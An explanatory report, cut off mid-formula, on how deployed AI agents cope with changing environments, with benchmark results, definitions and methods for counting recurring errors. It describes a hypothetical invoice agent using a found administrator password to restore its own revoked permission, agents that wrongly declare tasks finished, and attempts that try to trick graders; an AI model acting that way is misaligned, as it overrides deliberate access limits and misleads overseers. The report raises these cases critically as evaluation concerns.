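# Adaptability of deployed AI agents: recurring errors, learning from feedback and changing environments

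## What changes around a deployed agent and what can change inside it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools may let it search a database, send an email, run a program or enter a payment. Companies use agents for work such as customer service, software development and bookkeeping. Once an agent is in regular use, its surroundings keep changing as vendors rename data fields, managers revise rules and users start to want other things. Adaptability is, roughly, an agent's capacity to keep doing its job through such change and to stop repeating mistakes that somebody has already corrected. Researchers and regulators disagree on how to define the word, and their disagreement is easier to follow once the parts of an agent are clear.

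### The parts of an agent

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, reduce the construction to one line: an agent of this kind is a language model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model. It builds the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of the task and manages stored skills, which are reusable procedures. The model by itself only turns text into more text.

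In an invented example, a company's agent enters 200 supplier invoices a week into accounting software and gets about 10 wrong. The agent handles one invoice as follows.

1. The invoice arrives by email. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, any relevant notes from earlier invoices and the text of the invoice.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for example a search for the supplier's number.
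3. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the result and chooses the next call: find the purchase order, pick a cost account and a tax code, write the entry. The loop continues until the model returns a closing message in place of a call.
5. The harness stores the trajectory, the record of what the agent saw, reasoned, did and got back. It may also save a note for later invoices, such as where one supplier prints the order number.

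Every Friday an accounts clerk checks the week's entries and corrects the wrong ones. The error rate is 5 percent, which could come from ten unrelated slips or from one misunderstanding about a supplier who sends ten invoices a week. The recurrence rate, which is the share of later opportunities on which a known error occurs again, distinguishes the two cases.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts that can change: the model, the context (prompts and memory), the tools, and the architecture (the order of model and tool calls, which practitioners usually call the workflow). These parts change at very different speeds. The model changes slowly because its weights, the numbers that training produces, usually stay fixed between releases.

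Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the agent's choice as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, the probability of the next action $a_t$ given the latest observation $o_t$, the context $C_t$ and the model's weights $\theta$. Training changes $\theta$, but an agent that adapts through its context keeps $\theta$ fixed. What it learns can then affect its choices only through $C_t$, which contains the recent history, retrieved notes, summaries and feedback that the harness gives the model. Two copies of the same model can therefore handle the same invoice differently if their notes differ.

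Weights stay fixed partly because the company deploying an agent typically doesn't control them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, who trains the model, from the system deployer, who writes the system prompt and connects the tools, and the user, who sets the goal for a particular run. The invoice company is a deployer. It typically rents access to a model and cannot change the weights, but it can quickly rewrite its instructions, which are readable and easy to revert. A company that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, takes on part of the developer's role. Even then, retraining requires data, computing time and a new round of tests, because new weights can alter behaviour on every task.

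One exception is an experimental method described by Gao and colleagues. When the agent spots a case it is unsure about, it generates one synthetic training example, makes a small update to its weights and resets them afterwards. A more ordinary exception is when the developer replaces the model behind a service, which gives the deployer a different agent even though the deployer has changed nothing.

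### What changes outside, and how it arrives

The environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on or depends on: tools, data, rules, permissions and users. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in 18 simulated applications, sorts changes by whether they affect a rule, the structure of the data, a permission, a resource, the sequence of tools that completes an operation, or several of these. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an interface, such as a renamed field, from changes in what a value means when the field looks the same. Run and Ding also count changes in what the user wants. For the invented invoice agent, the main kinds of change look like this.

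| What changes | Invoice example | Where the agent could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The software vendor renames the field `due_date` to `payment_date` | The tool definition, if it lists the fields |
| Meaning of a value | Tax code 2 stood for the reduced rate and now stands for the standard rate | The documentation, or the stored entry |
| Rule | Invoices above 5,000 euros need a second approval; the limit was 10,000 | The company's policy document |
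| Permission | The agent may no longer create new suppliers | A refused call |
| Resource | Older purchase orders move to a separate archive | An empty search result |
| Preference | The finance manager wants costs split by project | A request, or a correction |

Numbers with unstable meanings, as in the tax-code case, are common. Xu and colleagues point out that the highest task priority is 1 in some interfaces to the to-do service Todoist and 4 in others. Weekday 0 is Monday in one standard Python function and Sunday in its JavaScript counterpart. These interfaces exist side by side, so a number's meaning can easily flip when a company swaps one connector for another. The examples do not show how often a vendor reverses a value in a running service.

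Whether a change matters also depends on how the agent works. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through typed commands. In its example, an agent assumes a directory is writable and saves its output there. If the directory becomes read-only, that plan fails, but an agent that writes somewhere else is unaffected. A list of what successful runs relied on is therefore a better guide to what will break than a list of everything that changed last month.

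Some changes are announced in a release note or a new instruction. Others are unannounced but produce an error, as when the agent tries to write to the read-only directory. Silent changes are unannounced and produce no error. They can occur with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for describing tools to agents. As Xu and colleagues note, a server can replace its tool definitions during a session, while an agent's notes from earlier sessions stay the same. The service may then accept a request in the old form and ignore the part it does not recognise. In a study they cite, four of five production endpoints ignored an undeclared parameter without returning an error. In the same study, 44 of 61 constraints stated only in prose failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that a machine could check.

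Whether a change goes unnoticed depends partly on the vendor's design. If the vendor rejects unknown fields, an agent that sends the old name of a renamed field gets an error message it can read. Strict checking doesn't catch the tax code change, because 2 is a valid value both before and after it.

Changes can also be abrupt, gradual or recurring. When a new tax rate takes effect on 1 January, every older example of the affected entries becomes misleading. When suppliers move from scanned paper to structured electronic invoices over a couple of years, the agent has to follow a slowly shifting mix. Year-end closing rules come back each December. According to Run and Ding, an agent's memory has to suppress old evidence quickly after an abrupt change, track gradual drift steadily, and preserve old evidence where conditions recur. An agent that keeps only recent notes handles one-way drift well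 but has no notes on year-end closing when December comes, so age alone is a bad reason to delete a note.

Run and Ding propose naming a test setting by the source of the change, its pattern over time and how observable it is. The tax-code case would be "meaning of a value, abrupt, silent". Such labels are useful because success after an announced change mostly shows that an agent can use an instruction, and is little evidence of whether it would have found the change unaided.

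### Three time scales of adaptation

Within one task, an agent adapts by reading a result and changing its plan. Gao and colleagues describe AdaPlanner, which predicts the feedback for each step. When the actual result differs, AdaPlanner revises the whole plan and resumes from an intermediate point. Similarly, the invoice agent tries the archive when a search for a purchase order returns nothing.

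A new task often begins with a fresh conversation, so the agent loses its discovery of the archive unless the harness saves it. Huang and colleagues isolate the effect of saving information between tasks by running every agent twice through the same series of tasks. In one run, the agent keeps its memory, skills and retrievable history. In the other, the harness clears them after each task, though the agent can still learn during a task.

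Good performance on one time scale can hide failure on the next. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which the delivery directory moves but the delivery policy stays the same. One agent may track down the new location and deliver correctly, yet never update the outdated path in its notes. Another may rewrite the memory entry and lose policy details that still apply. A grader that checks only the delivered result gives both agents the same score as one that corrected the path and kept the policy.

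People usually make the changes across versions. They edit the instructions, replace a tool, add a checking step to the workflow, switch to a newer model or retrain the existing one. Singh and colleagues, for example, trained models on tasks in altered environments and improved their performance on altered tasks that were not part of the training. The boundary with learning across tasks is not sharp, because a note that the agent saves on Tuesday can change Wednesday's entries as much as an edited prompt would. The practical difference is that a release gives people an occasion to test the change.

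### Kinds of feedback

An agent, or the people who maintain it, can correct only the errors that some signal reveals. Tool errors are the easiest signal to get. They arrive immediately and often identify the faulty field. In the invoice example, the agent had a chance to fix any entry the accounting software rejected. But the software accepted the 10 wrong entries a week, so tool errors are nearly useless for correcting them.

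Test results come from a program that compares the outcome with a known answer or a fixed condition. Xu and colleagues check the stored state of a service after the task, which catches calls that the service accepted but partly ignored. Nobody has the full answer for a live invoice in advance, but a program can still check that the line amounts add up to the total or that the invoice number is not already in the system.

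User ratings cost the company little, but they are sparse and vague. A thumbs-down, for example, does not show which field was wrong. Gao and colleagues also mention implicit signals in what users do next. A manager gives this kind of feedback by reopening an entry and changing the cost account.

Expert corrections provide the most information per case, but they take up the clerk's time, which is the scarcest resource. When the clerk replaces tax code 2 with tax code 3, the correction records the right value but often not the reason for the change. The agent may have misread this invoice, the supplier may be a special case, or the code may have changed for everyone.

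Finally, a second language model can judge the work against written criteria. Huang and colleagues use fixed programs to grade the task results and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to assess whether the agents' saved notes contain the right facts. This split is sensible because free text is hard to grade with a fixed program. A judging model can grade thousands of cases, but its mistakes are recorded as if they were the agent's, so someone has to compare a sample of its scores with an expert's.

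### What counts as adaptability

A policy paper from Inria (2026), the French national research institute for digital science, quotes a survey published by IEEE, the engineering association, that includes adaptability in its definition of agentic AI. The paper's short version lists five characteristics of agentic AI, including memory and tool use but not adaptability. It also states that agentic AI has no broadly accepted legal or technical definition.

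Shavit and colleagues treat adaptability as a matter of degree. It is one of four components in their definition of "agenticness", along with the complexity of the goals, the complexity of the environment and independent execution. For adaptability they ask: "How well can the system adapt and react to novel or unexpected circumstances?" In their example, a rule-based customer-service system is less adaptable than a human representative, who can handle unforeseen requests. This definition fits an agent's first encounter with a change but hardly applies to repeated ones. If the invoice agent picks the wrong tax code for a supplier whose entries the clerk has already corrected nine times, the situation is not novel. The definition also doesn't specify a time scale or a way to measure adaptability.

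The EU AI Act uses the related word "adaptiveness" for something else. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adaptiveness means self-learning that lets behaviour change during use, so that the same input may give a different result than before. Because the definition says "may", a system that never learns after release can still be an AI system under the Act.

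On a plain reading, an agent that saves notes and acts on them fits this description even though its weights are fixed. However, the guidelines' passage on adaptiveness does not mention memory or prompts, so the question is open. It has some importance because the Act attaches specific duties to high-risk systems that keep learning. The definition also sets no standard of success, so saving a note that gives the agent the wrong tax code still counts as adaptiveness. Conversely, an agent that reads a changed tool definition and responds correctly, but stores nothing, may show no self-learning.

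Singh and colleagues supply the missing standard by defining adaptation as "task-consistent recovery", which means that the agent revises the strategy the change has broken and still completes the original task, by whatever route. This is the easiest of the three definitions to test. It yields a measure called the adaptation gap, which is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the same tasks in a changed environment. The definition is narrow because it requires the goal to stay fixed, which excludes the finance manager's new wish for costs by project. It also does not require the agent to remember anything, so an agent that rediscovers the archive for every invoice counts as recovering each time.

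The definition also leaves out whether the agent is authorized to do what it does. In the read-only directory example, Singh and colleagues count it as adaptation if the agent restores write access and then finishes the job. That is reasonable on a test machine, but in a finance department someone may have removed the access on purpose. Suppose the invoice agent can no longer create suppliers, finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to restore its own permission. If the invoice then gets entered, this is a recovery under the definition. Most accountants would prefer an agent that stopped and asked, but under the same definition that is a failure unless the invoice still gets entered.

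## Testing whether an agent copes with a changed environment

Singh and colleagues propose defining adaptation as task-consistent recovery, which leads directly to a test with two versions of the same task. The agent works once in the original environment and once in a copy where one thing has changed. Both versions have the same instruction and the same grader, the program that decides whether the result is correct. The agent starts each attempt without experience from earlier tasks, so the test measures whether it can find and handle a change unaided, but not whether its own notes from earlier tasks would mislead it.

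For the comparison to be fair, the change has to break something that a successful attempt relied on, and the changed task has to remain solvable. Suppose the designer of a test for the invented invoice agent swaps the meanings of tax codes 2 and 3. If the documentation still gives the old meanings and a stored entry shows only the code, no agent could discover the swap, so the test would not measure adaptability. The designer has to leave some evidence, such as the tax amount in the stored entry, and then complete the task using that evidence to confirm that it is solvable. The grader also has to work in both versions, so it should check for the reduced rate, because a grader that looks for code 2 would reject the correct entry after the swap.

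### Building a pair step by step

Singh and colleagues automate this work with AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, fills every role, including solving the tasks and inventing and checking the changes. The steps below follow their example of a directory that becomes read-only, with some details added for this report.

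1. **Solve the original task.** GPT-5.5 makes eight attempts, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one passes the grader. In the example, the successful attempts save a file in `/workspace`.
2. **List the assumptions.** The model compares successful and failed attempts and lists what success depended on without the instruction guaranteeing it. An assumption can concern what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is permitted to do or how the environment responds. That `/workspace` is writable is an assumption about permission.
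3. **Propose changes.** For each relevant type of assumption, the model describes five changes that would make one false. It scores them for feasibility and for their likely effect on the agent's behaviour, and AGNI removes near-duplicates. One proposal makes `/workspace` read-only.
4. **Build the changed environment.** The model edits the environment and writes an adapted solution, for instance one that restores write access before saving the file. If the build or the adapted solution fails, the model gets one chance to repair it.
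5. **Run the solutions.** In the changed environment, the adapted solution must pass and the original solution must fail. GPT-5.5 must also pass at least one of eight fresh attempts, without being told about the change.
6. **Read the attempts.** The model goes through the fresh attempts turn by turn. AGNI discards the pair if any passing attempt shows no adaptation, or if any attempt tries to trick the grader.

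Step 5 requires the original solution to fail, which rules out irrelevant changes, such as making a directory read-only when the solution never wrote to it. The fresh attempts test whether an agent that was not told about the change can still complete the task. The adapted solution does not show this, because it came from a model that knew about the change.

The finished pairs are more varied than the directory example. In one, the environment stores log files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" returns zero matches and no error message. In another, a hidden setting adds a folder name to every file the agent puts into an archive.

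### What the three measures isolate

The test needs a third version, in which the instruction discloses the change but gives no advice on how to deal with it. With $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ as the success rates on the original, changed and disclosed versions, Singh and colleagues add a disclosure gain and a recovery fraction to the adaptation gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

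$$\Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

$$\rho_{\text{rec}} = \Delta_{\text{disc}} / \Delta_{\text{adapt}}$$

The adaptation gap is the total drop in an agent's success rate after an unannounced change. It reflects both the difficulty of working out what has changed and any extra work the changed environment requires. The disclosure gain is the part of this drop that the agent recovers when told about the change, and the recovery fraction is the disclosure gain divided by the gap. Suppose an agent solves 90 percent of the original tasks, 60 percent of the changed ones, and 81 percent of the changed ones when told about the change. The gap is 30 points, the disclosure gain is 21 points and the recovery fraction is 0.7. The agent still loses the other 9 points when it knows what has changed. When the gap is close to zero, the recovery fraction is meaningless because a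 fluctuation of a point or two can double it.

### Results for seven models

Singh and colleagues built pairs from three collections of terminal tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals (the ET-eval set), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Seven models made five attempts at each task. The table gives success rates in percent, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones. The last column is calculated from the TB-2 figures.

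| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 | Share of TB-2 success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 | 38.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 | 18.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 | 52.5% |
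| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 | 58.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 | 67.3% |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 | |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. Because the changes target assumptions in GPT-5.5's solutions, the other models might have avoided them by solving the tasks differently, but they rarely did. Depending on the model and set, 90.7 to 99.0 percent of attempts touched the changed component.

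The adaptation gap is a poor way to rank models because a model with a low initial success rate has fewer points to lose. On TB-2, GPT-5.4-mini starts at 75.9 percent and loses 29.3 points, while GPT-OSS-120B starts at 28.0 percent and loses 14.7. GPT-OSS-120B has the smaller gap, but it loses 52.5 percent of its initial success rate, compared with 38.6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral-Large-3 starts at 21.1 percent, so its gap would be smaller than GPT-5.4-mini's even if it failed every changed task.

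The relative loss is divided by the model's original success rate, so when that rate is low, a few tasks can change the result a lot. Weak models also tend to succeed on easier tasks, so two models' losses may reflect different kinds of tasks. The success rates on changed tasks, 46.6 and 13.3 percent, are probably the first figures to compare when choosing between these two models for a changing environment. To measure adaptation specifically, it is fairer to compare the models only on tasks that both reliably solve in the original environment than to compare their absolute or relative losses.

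Success rates on the original tasks are not a safe substitute for testing on changed ones. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini is about 2 points ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but about 13 points behind on the changed ones.

Performance also depends on how much a model reasons before each action. GPT-5.4-mini solves 41.5 percent of the changed ET-eval tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6, however, does best at medium effort, with 74.7 percent, and falls to 70.8 percent at high effort. Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini at high effort but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 without reasoning, so the table compares particular configurations and may understate what some of the models can do.

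### Where the attempts go wrong

On ET-eval, telling the agent about the change closed an average of 71.7 percent of the gap, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 percent across models. This suggests that deployers could prevent much of the damage from changes they know about by copying the vendor's release note into the agent's instructions.

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn by whether the agent had encountered evidence of a change in the environment, recognised it as unexpected, diagnosed the cause, and revised its strategy successfully. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 percent of attempts and revised its strategy successfully in 77.5 percent, compared with only 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Agents that adapted less well more often repeated a failed approach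 or declared the task finished right after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

The log-file task illustrates the difference. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the raw bytes, identified the new encoding and reported the correct numbers. In another, GPT-5.5, the stronger model overall, also treated the zeros as suspect, but ran more searches of the same kind and concluded that the words were absent.

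GPT-OSS-120B completed the task 64 percent of the time when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, and 22 percent of the time when it revised without a diagnosis. All seven models showed the same pattern. This does not prove that diagnosis causes success, because a problem with an obvious cause is easier to diagnose and may also be easier to fix.

An agent can detect some changes in its environment only by testing its own work. GPT-5.5, for example, had to build a login service in an environment where a hidden setting stopped the service from starting. In one attempt, the model built the program and confirmed that the file existed, but stopped there and so never saw evidence of the problem. In another, it launched the program, read the resulting error and fixed the setting.

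### Training on changed environments

A company that fine-tunes its own model can include changed environments in the training. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that favors attempts that score better than others at the same task. The test tasks were separate from the training tasks.

Training on unchanged tasks raised success on the original ET-eval tasks from 36.3 to 56.9 percent, but success on the changed ones rose only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent, so the adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. When changed versions replaced half of the training tasks, success on changed tasks reached 27.6 percent with almost no loss on the originals, and it reached 29.5 percent when the training set contained both versions of the same tasks.

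Training that required the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success on changed tasks further, to 37.9 percent. Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly added less than one percentage point at best, and one such reward reduced success to 25.1 percent. Under that reward, the model diagnosed or revised far more often after a failure, but the share of its commands that failed also rose from 17.0 to 41.2 percent. Evaluators therefore cannot treat a high count of diagnosing steps as evidence of good diagnosis.

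These gains carried over only slightly to TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source. Success on changed tasks there rose from 2.7 to 5.0 percent with the paired training set.

### When tools fail or return something different

AGNI changes whatever a successful attempt relied on. Other tests focus on the replies an agent gets from its tools. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit failures, such as a "not found" error, from implicit ones, where the tool returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative stock count. Either kind can be transient, so a second call works, or permanent, so the agent has to use another tool or stop. The paper's benchmark, ToolMaze, combines 400 tasks with the four resulting kinds of failure and a version without failures.

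The main measure is the recovery rate, which is the share of attempts meeting the injected failure in which the agent responded validly by retrying, using an alternative or stopping when the task had become impossible. AGNI cannot reward stopping because all its tasks are solvable. ToolMaze therefore also covers cases in which the invoice agent should hand the work to a person.

Nine models were tested with a prompt that warned of tool failures and described ways to recover. On average, they recovered from 81.4 percent of explicit transient failures and about 28 percent of implicit transient ones. For permanent failures, the rates were 38.1 percent and about 18 percent. The gap between the recovery rates for explicit and implicit failures averages 37.15 points. The gap is smaller for permanent failures, mainly because the recovery rate for explicit ones is already low.

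Without the warning, which was only a few sentences long, the models did much worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75 percent of tasks with an implicit transient failure under the standard prompt and 43.25 percent with the warning. However, Zhu and colleagues designed the warning only for tasks with failures, so the results don't show whether a warned agent would waste time distrusting tools that work. A deployer who adds such a warning should also test the agent on unchanged tasks.

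An implicit failure in this sense differs slightly from a silent change, which can be even harder to notice. A negative stock count looks wrong by itself, but an agent has fewer signs to notice when a tax code changes silently.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine milder changes that an agent should handle easily. In their format test, a tool that used to return structured data (JSON) returns the same information as a table or a plain text log. In two tests of corrective feedback, the tool's reply either identifies an obsolete value and its replacement or directs the agent to a different tool. To pass, the agent only has to follow the message in its next call. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a message that supplier 1024 is now supplier 2048.

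The three tests separate abilities that a single success rate would combine. An agent that fails after a format shift may be unable to extract a familiar fact from an unfamiliar layout. An agent that fails after a redirection was given a correct instruction but kept to its old plan. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, in a stable environment and then exposed it to these and other shifts. Its performance declined to varying degrees, whether it had been trained on example solutions or by reinforcement learning. Because the model is small and the tasks are synthetic, the test designs are more useful for testing current agents than the size of the decline.

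### Many disturbances at once

In real environments, several things usually change at once. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several disturbances in a grid puzzle. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only a small area around itself, and some of what it sees is wrong. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent is moved to another location every 50, and after 100 steps its actions become less reliable or more expensive.

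Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. Gemini 3 Pro won most often on the smallest grid (50 percent) and the largest (38 percent), and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one (42 percent). Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the changing ranking to how well each model's strategy suits the conditions. Chance could also explain much of the change, since Gemini 3 Flash won only one more game than GPT-5.2 on the middle grid (42 versus 40 percent).

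The puzzle also shows how hard it is to interpret a combined test. The main results include no games without disturbances, so the adaptation gap cannot be calculated, and a loss may mean only that the puzzle is hard. Except for Qwen3, which won only one game, the models' winning games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average. Many wins must therefore have come before the change at step 100, so those games did not test adaptation to it.

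In games with only one disturbance, frequent jumps helped GPT-5.2, which won nearly every game when it moved to another location every 10 steps. Each point in these comparisons is based on only five games, but the result suggests that a disturbance can make a task easier. Combining disturbances in one test is realistic and can reveal failures that testing them separately would miss. To explain such a failure, the tester still needs an undisturbed version for comparison and a record of which changes the agent encountered.

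### What a test report must state

Run and Ding provide a nine-item checklist for reporting experiments in changing environments. They wrote it for models that learn by trial and error through their context alone, but most of it applies directly to agents that use tools. The table restates the items and fills them in for AGNI's test of the seven models.

| Item | What to state | AGNI |
|---|---|---|
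| Change | What changes and when; whether it is abrupt, gradual or recurring | One assumption per task, false from the start |
| Observability | Whether the agent is told, sees an error or must infer the change | Undisclosed; evidence ranges from an error message to a wrong count |
| Training exposure | Whether training included similar changes | Unknown for these models |
| Context policy | What the harness saves, retrieves, compresses and deletes between tasks | Each attempt starts afresh |
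| Budget | Limits on context, memory, time and computing | At most 32 turns, with 8,192 tokens per response |
| Baselines | Comparison runs that help to interpret the score | Original task and disclosed change |
| Course over time | Success before the change, just after it, during recovery and when old conditions return | Not applicable to a single task |
| Ablations | Effect of removing or adding one ingredient | Reasoning effort, for three models |
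| Uncertainty | Variation across repeats and across different changes | Five attempts per task; main success rates without error ranges |

If a model saw the original tasks or their solutions in training, it will do well on them for reasons unrelated to skill, and the measured adaptation gap will be too large. For agents that use tools, the report should also name the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the harness and the agent's permissions. It should say which recoveries count as success, including whether an agent may restore its own access and whether it can ever pass by stopping to ask.

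Run and Ding also require paired runs to be identical except for the one thing under test. It is easy to break this rule by accident. For example, the disclosed version has a longer instruction than the undisclosed one, so a careful tester would add a neutral sentence, about as long as the disclosure, to the undisclosed version.

### The limits of injected changes

The size of an adaptation gap depends partly on which changes the test includes. AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working or that GPT-5.5 fails to overcome in eight attempts. Singh and colleagues then sampled the remaining pairs to include small, medium and large drops in success. The average gap of 30.7 points on ET-eval is therefore the loss from changes selected for breaking the original solution. If only one vendor update in ten affected something the agent relied on, and each such update lowered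 success by 30 points, the average loss per update would be 3 points.

GPT-5.5's role in the construction also affects its own results. The filter raises its score by removing tasks that it cannot solve, including any that another model could. The changes lower its score because they target its habits. The net effect is unclear.

The evidence that the changes are realistic is also weak. GPT-5.5, which invented the changes, rated how plausibly each condition could arise in practice, and it gave 72 percent of the 345 pairs a 4 or 5 out of 5. Singh and colleagues note that the test does not show that agents adapt reliably to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended deployment.

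A deployer can reduce the problem by building pairs from changes in its own history. The invoice company could go through last year's release notes, policy revisions and permission changes, recreate each change in a test copy of the accounting software, and run the agent before and after it. That would give a realistic mix of changes, including harmless ones. But the set would be small and limited to changes that somebody noticed, so the company would still have to inject silent ones.

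## Counting errors that come back

The tests described so far give the agent a fresh start on every task, so they measure how it handles a problem it has not met before. A company that uses an agent every day also needs to know whether last week's mistakes will happen again. The recurrence rate measures this for one known error:

$$\text{recurrence rate} = \frac{\text{times the error occurs again}}{\text{later opportunities for it}}$$

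An error can come back within the same task, in a later task, or after someone has corrected it. The definitions of "the same error" and "an opportunity to repeat it" differ in each case.

| Where the error returns | What counts as the same error | What counts as an opportunity | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a task | The same call, after a failure that a retry cannot fix | Each later step at which the agent could make the call again | The agent resubmits an entry that the software has just rejected |
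| In later tasks | An error with the same cause | Each later task in which that cause could produce an error | The agent misreads the date on another supplier's invoice in the same way |
| After a correction | An error that the correction covers | Each covered task after the correction took effect | The agent misreads the date after the clerk has explained the format |

Opportunities are harder to count than errors, because someone has to look through the tasks that went well. The count also has to be limited to tasks where the agent could have made that specific error. Suppose the invented invoice agent sometimes reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the supplier means 3 April. It cannot make this mistake with 25/04/2026, because there is no 25th month. If the company counted every day-first invoice as an opportunity, the error rate would fall in the second half of each month even if the agent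 had learned nothing.

### A correction that halves the count but not the rate

In week 1, the agent enters 30 invoices with day-first dates that could also be read as month-first, and gets 6 of the dates wrong. On Friday the clerk notices the pattern and adds an instruction that these suppliers write the day first. In week 2 the agent enters 15 such invoices and gets 3 wrong. The error rate is 20 percent in both weeks, but a weekly report would show date errors falling from 6 to 3 because the suppliers sent half as many of these invoices.

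The company can't conclude that the correction failed, either. The 95 percent confidence interval for 3 errors in 15 invoices (by Wilson's method) runs from about 7 to 45 percent, so the true rate could have fallen by more than half or doubled.

Even a perfect second week would leave some doubt. If the agent still had a 20 percent chance of misreading each date, it would get all 15 right about 3.5 percent of the time ($0.8^{15} \approx 0.035$). This calculation treats the old rate as exactly 20 percent, although the interval for week 1 is about 10 to 37 percent. Comparing the two weeks accounts for this uncertainty. If the correction had no effect and six errors fell at random among the 45 invoices, all six would be in week 1 about 7 percent of the time.

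Smaller improvements take much longer to confirm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 20 to 10 percent, the company would need about 200 such invoices before the correction and 200 after it, which would take months at 15 to 30 a week.

All of these figures assume that each invoice is an independent trial. If the 15 invoices come from three suppliers and the agent always treats a given supplier's dates the same way, the company has closer to three observations than 15. The timing of the correction can also mislead, because people tend to write corrections after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway.

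The company can get an answer sooner by testing the agent's decision directly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, freeze an agent's state just before the point at which an error is likely and prompt the model for its next action. The invoice company could do this for a few hundred stored invoices, freezing the agent just before it fills in the date, and compare the results with and without the new instruction. The test should include suppliers who write the month first, because an agent that now reads every date as day-first would have a recurrence rate of zero but would misread those suppliers' dates.

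### Labelling errors from trajectories

To calculate any of these rates, someone has to find the errors in the stored trajectories and decide where each one begins and ends. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, provide a usable set of rules. They labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories of agents that operate websites and desktop applications. For each error they recorded three points where the trajectory shows them:

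- **Onset** is the step at which the error first occurs.
- **Recognition** is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something aimed at correcting it.
- **Recovery** is the first step at which the environment shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone.

Each label also includes the evidence from the environment needed to count the error as resolved, since an agent's claim that it has fixed something is not evidence that it has. An agent can recover from an error without recognizing it, because it sometimes leaves a dead end by carrying on with the task.

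Duan and colleagues count repeated failed attempts as one error until the agent recovers, and count a new error if the same error occurs again after a confirmed recovery. An agent that submits the same rejected entry six times has therefore made one error, whereas counting repeated calls gives five repeats. Both methods are defensible, but error counts from different reports can't be compared unless the method is given in each.

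Two language models labelled the trajectories separately, and three researchers checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trajectory and chose the label together. They could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, so they may have accepted some mistakes they would not have made themselves.

Labels for errors that return in later tasks need more detail. "Wrong date" is too broad, because a blurred scan and a misunderstood format both produce wrong dates but need different corrections. The label should record what went wrong and, separately, why. If the error returns after a correction, the label should also record whether the correction was in the agent's context at the time. This shows whether the harness failed to supply the correction or the agent failed to apply it. Better retrieval won't help if the agent already had the correction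 in its context.

A count of repeated failures also misses successful steps that the agent repeats needlessly. Zhang and colleagues classify redoing a completed step as an action that contradicts the agent's own history. If an agent enters the same invoice twice, both calls are valid, but the supplier may get paid twice.

### When the record of a failure causes a repeat

After a failed call, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this made six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to make that call again.

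Gumaan's measure is the corrective gain. If $a$ is the failed call, $C$ the context before the attempt and $C'$ the same context with the failed call and error message added, then

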